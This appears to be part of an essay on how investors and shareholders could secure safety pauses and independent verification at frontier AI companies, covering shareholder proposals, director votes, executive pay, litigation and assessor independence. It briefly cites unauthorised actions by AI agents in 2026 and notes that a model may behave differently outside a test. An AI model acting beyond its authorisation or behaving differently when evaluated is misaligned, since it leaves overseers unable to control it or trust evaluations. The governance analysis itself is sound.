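Manesh (2026) argues in *More Cos. Will Copy SpaceX's Shareholder Proposal Opt-Out* that SpaceX has in effect opted out of shareholder proposals. Bruce Herbert, an investor, told Sen, Kerber and McGee that SpaceX "closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously".

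OpenAI has postponed its listing, so its future shareholders still have time to bargain. Large funds could tell the company now which protections for a safety pause they want in its charter. The Council wrote to SpaceX only three days before SpaceX's listing, and SpaceX kept the provisions the Council objected to. An earlier request might be more effective, though a popular company can usually find other buyers for its shares.

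### Ask for yearly outside verification

A shareholder could ask a company to have an outsider check each year whether it followed its own safety framework. A request to Alphabet might read:

> Resolved: Shareholders request that the board publish a yearly report by an independent assessor on whether Alphabet followed its Frontier Safety Framework when developing and releasing AI models. The report should describe any departures from the framework and any changes that weakened it. Alphabet should prepare the report at reasonable cost and omit confidential information and details that could help someone misuse a model.

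Alphabet would probably object first that testing models is ordinary business. The filer could answer that the unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 made testing a matter of public policy. The micromanagement objection looks weak, because the draft doesn't choose the tests, set a danger threshold or tell Alphabet when to release anything. Alphabet could also point to its own safety reports and claim it has already done the work, but those reports aren't independent verification. An objection based on economic relevance wouldn't help, because AI is too important to Alphabet.

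The bigger risk is that Alphabet excludes the draft proposal because of a past vote. The 2026 request for Alphabet's audit committee to oversee AI won 3.7 per cent, below every threshold for filing again. Amazon kept a proposal for a report on AI sales off its ballot that year by arguing that it repeated an earlier subject, and Alphabet could try the same here. The draft therefore avoids human rights and the duties of board committees, the subjects of the 2026 request. If Alphabet excluded it anyway, the filer would have to sue to get it back on the ballot.

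A tougher proposal might do less good. As You Sow's *Tesla Inc* (2025) asks Tesla's board to seek shareholder approval before making proposals harder to file. A similar proposal could ask Alphabet's board to seek approval before weakening the safety framework. But shareholders who wanted faster releases might vote to weaken it, and Page and Brin would decide the result in any case.

The draft would need 5 per cent of the vote to be submitted again, which means winning about 13 per cent of the votes that Page and Brin don't control. By the same estimate, the audit committee request won about 10 per cent of those votes and the request for an outside assessment of misinformation won 24 per cent. The draft is closer in form to the misinformation request. BlackRock would probably oppose it. Norway's fund might support it, because the fund compares companies with their competitors, and both Anthropic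 and OpenAI have promised access for independent evaluators.

Even if the request succeeded, Alphabet would still choose the assessor and write the framework. If the framework never required a pause, Alphabet could release a dangerous model and the assessor could truthfully report that the company had followed the framework.

### Vote against directors after a broken commitment

Most investors with a policy on AI would vote against a director only after serious harm. They could instead announce that they will vote against the directors responsible for safety if a company releases a model before meeting its own published conditions. They could do this without filing a shareholder proposal, and the policy could apply before anyone gets hurt.

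Investors would need to know which directors to blame. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October, according to KSL, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Outside shareholders can't remove either of them if the trust and the founders object.

Investors could vote out directors at Microsoft, but no director there has had even a tenth of the vote go against them in recent years. A more realistic aim is to embarrass a director with 20 or 30 per cent opposition. Where directors are still elected by plurality, so that unopposed candidates can't lose, investors can first ask for majority voting. Snowflake's shareholders approved such a request in 2026, according to Intelligize's *Corporate Governance Rockets to Top of Shareholder Concerns*.

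The threat also works only if investors have evidence that the company broke its promise. If it did so secretly, they would need an outside assessor, a regulator or an employee to tell them.

### Tie executive pay to safety

Executive pay can discourage a pause even when nobody intends it to. Suppose $6 million of an executive's $10 million bonus depends on meeting a yearly revenue target. If a three-month pause makes the company miss that target, the executive loses $6 million because the company kept its promise. The board's pay committee could prevent this by lowering the target to allow for the pause.

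It could also tie part of the bonus to an outside assessor's findings. The bonus should reward prompt reporting of incidents and penalize releases that break the framework. Paying executives for having no incidents would give them a reason to hide incidents.

Shareholders can press for these terms by voting on pay or against the members of the pay committee. But the pay vote is advisory, and Alphabet won't hold its next one until 2029. The larger problem is that founders and senior executives often own so much stock that a bonus hardly matters to them. A fall in the share price could cost them far more than the $6 million in the example.

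### Promise not to punish a pause

A large investor could publicly promise not to vote against directors, or for an activist's rival candidates, because the company delayed a model for safety. That would weaken one argument for rushing, that shareholders would revolt over a delay. The promise would matter most coming from index funds, which can't sell the shares and may have enough votes to protect a board.

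If an investor's promise had no conditions, a company could describe any late product as a safety pause. The investor could limit its promise to cases in which the company explains the danger, says what it must fix, and lets an outside assessor confirm both. The promise would still be hard to enforce, and it couldn't stop other shareholders from selling or employees from leaving.

At Anthropic, lenders, suppliers and partners may matter more to a pause than shareholders who vote. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), so Anthropic could put some of that money at risk if it lost customers during a long pause. Google could agree to suspend the targets during a safety pause that an outside assessor had confirmed. It might not mind Anthropic slowing down, since the two compete,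 but a pause could also hurt Google, which owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price and rents computing power to AI companies.

Anthropic can afford a short pause without investors' help. The Tech Portal reports that it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, not counting the money from its listing, and $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year. It would also keep selling its existing models while training stopped. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because its commitments total about $895 billion and meeting them depends on continued growth.

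### Sue over misleading safety statements

Investors can sue a company that misled them about safety and cost them money. A promise to take "as long as is necessary" is much harder to prove false than a statement that outsiders tested a model before release, especially if the company says it later changed its mind.

Section 11 of the Securities Act gives buyers in a new listing a strong remedy for important false statements in the registration document, but they must trace their shares to that document. The Council of Institutional Investors warns that tracing becomes practically impossible once older, unregistered shares mix with the new ones. SpaceX let some insiders sell within a few months. Anthropic let employees other than its founders sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, so its investors may face this tracing problem.

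For later statements, investors usually rely on Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. They must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their loss.

SpaceX has made suing harder still. Under its bylaws, claims about its registration document must generally go to the Texas Business Court, while fraud claims go to arbitration in Houston, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*. The bylaws ban class actions in both. An investor who lost $500 because of a false statement about xAI's safety tests would have to sue alone, which would cost more than they could recover.

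New York and California pension officials Levine, DiNapoli and Frost objected in *Letter to SpaceX re* that arbitration also keeps the law from developing through public court decisions. Manesh notes in *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* that the courts have not yet decided whether SpaceX may impose the ban.

Lawsuits come too late to secure a promised pause, and the company's current shareholders partly pay for any settlement. Lawsuits may also lead companies to promise less, because a lawyer worried about Section 11 liability would rather see "we take safety seriously" in a prospectus than a list of conditions for stopping.

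### What investors said when developers slowed down

Searches of news from July to December 2026 found no large institutional shareholder that publicly promised to support a safety pause or threatened to punish a company for one. The searches covered OpenAI's training pauses, Amodei's September call for a slower pace, Anthropic's November delay, and the White House accord on internal controls that six companies signed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was moving resources to safety during its August pause. OpenAI's investors may have discussed the pause with management in private.

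Some investors saw a benefit in guardrails, but others focused mainly on the business. When Anthropic listed, Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors told Moran he expected the company to "garner a large slice of the opportunity".

Investors' purchases are better evidence of their views than their silence. Two months after Amodei's call, Anthropic sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, at a price above its proposed range. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC invested another $26 billion. Talk of slowing down evidently didn't deter these investors. They may have trusted Amodei's judgement or doubted that he would ever stop for long.

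Institutions have spoken much more openly about their own rights than about pauses in AI training. The Council and the pension officials named the exact SpaceX bylaws they wanted removed, but no comparable group has publicly told a developer what it should do before resuming training.

### Can investors judge a pause?

Fund managers generally can't tell whether a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Depending on whether they are cautious or impatient, they might applaud a needless delay or dismiss a necessary one as an excuse for slow work. Executives know far more, but they have a financial interest in the answer.

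Outside assessors could supply some of the knowledge investors lack, much as auditors check accounts that shareholders cannot check themselves. Amodei's September plan began with wider access for independent evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would offer the same. If those evaluators publish their conclusions, investors could base votes, pay conditions and public support on them.

This reply works well for a narrow question, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised. It works less well for deciding whether a model is safe, because evaluators may disagree and a model may behave differently outside a test. Financial auditors also work from agreed accounting standards, whereas each AI developer largely writes its own safety rules.

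An assessor also needs to be free to give an unwelcome answer. A company that can dismiss its assessor at will could replace a strict one with a lenient one. Investors could ask that the assessor have a fixed term and direct access to the board, and that the company publicly explain any dismissal. Even investors who don't understand the model could notice if a company dismissed its assessor a week before resuming training.
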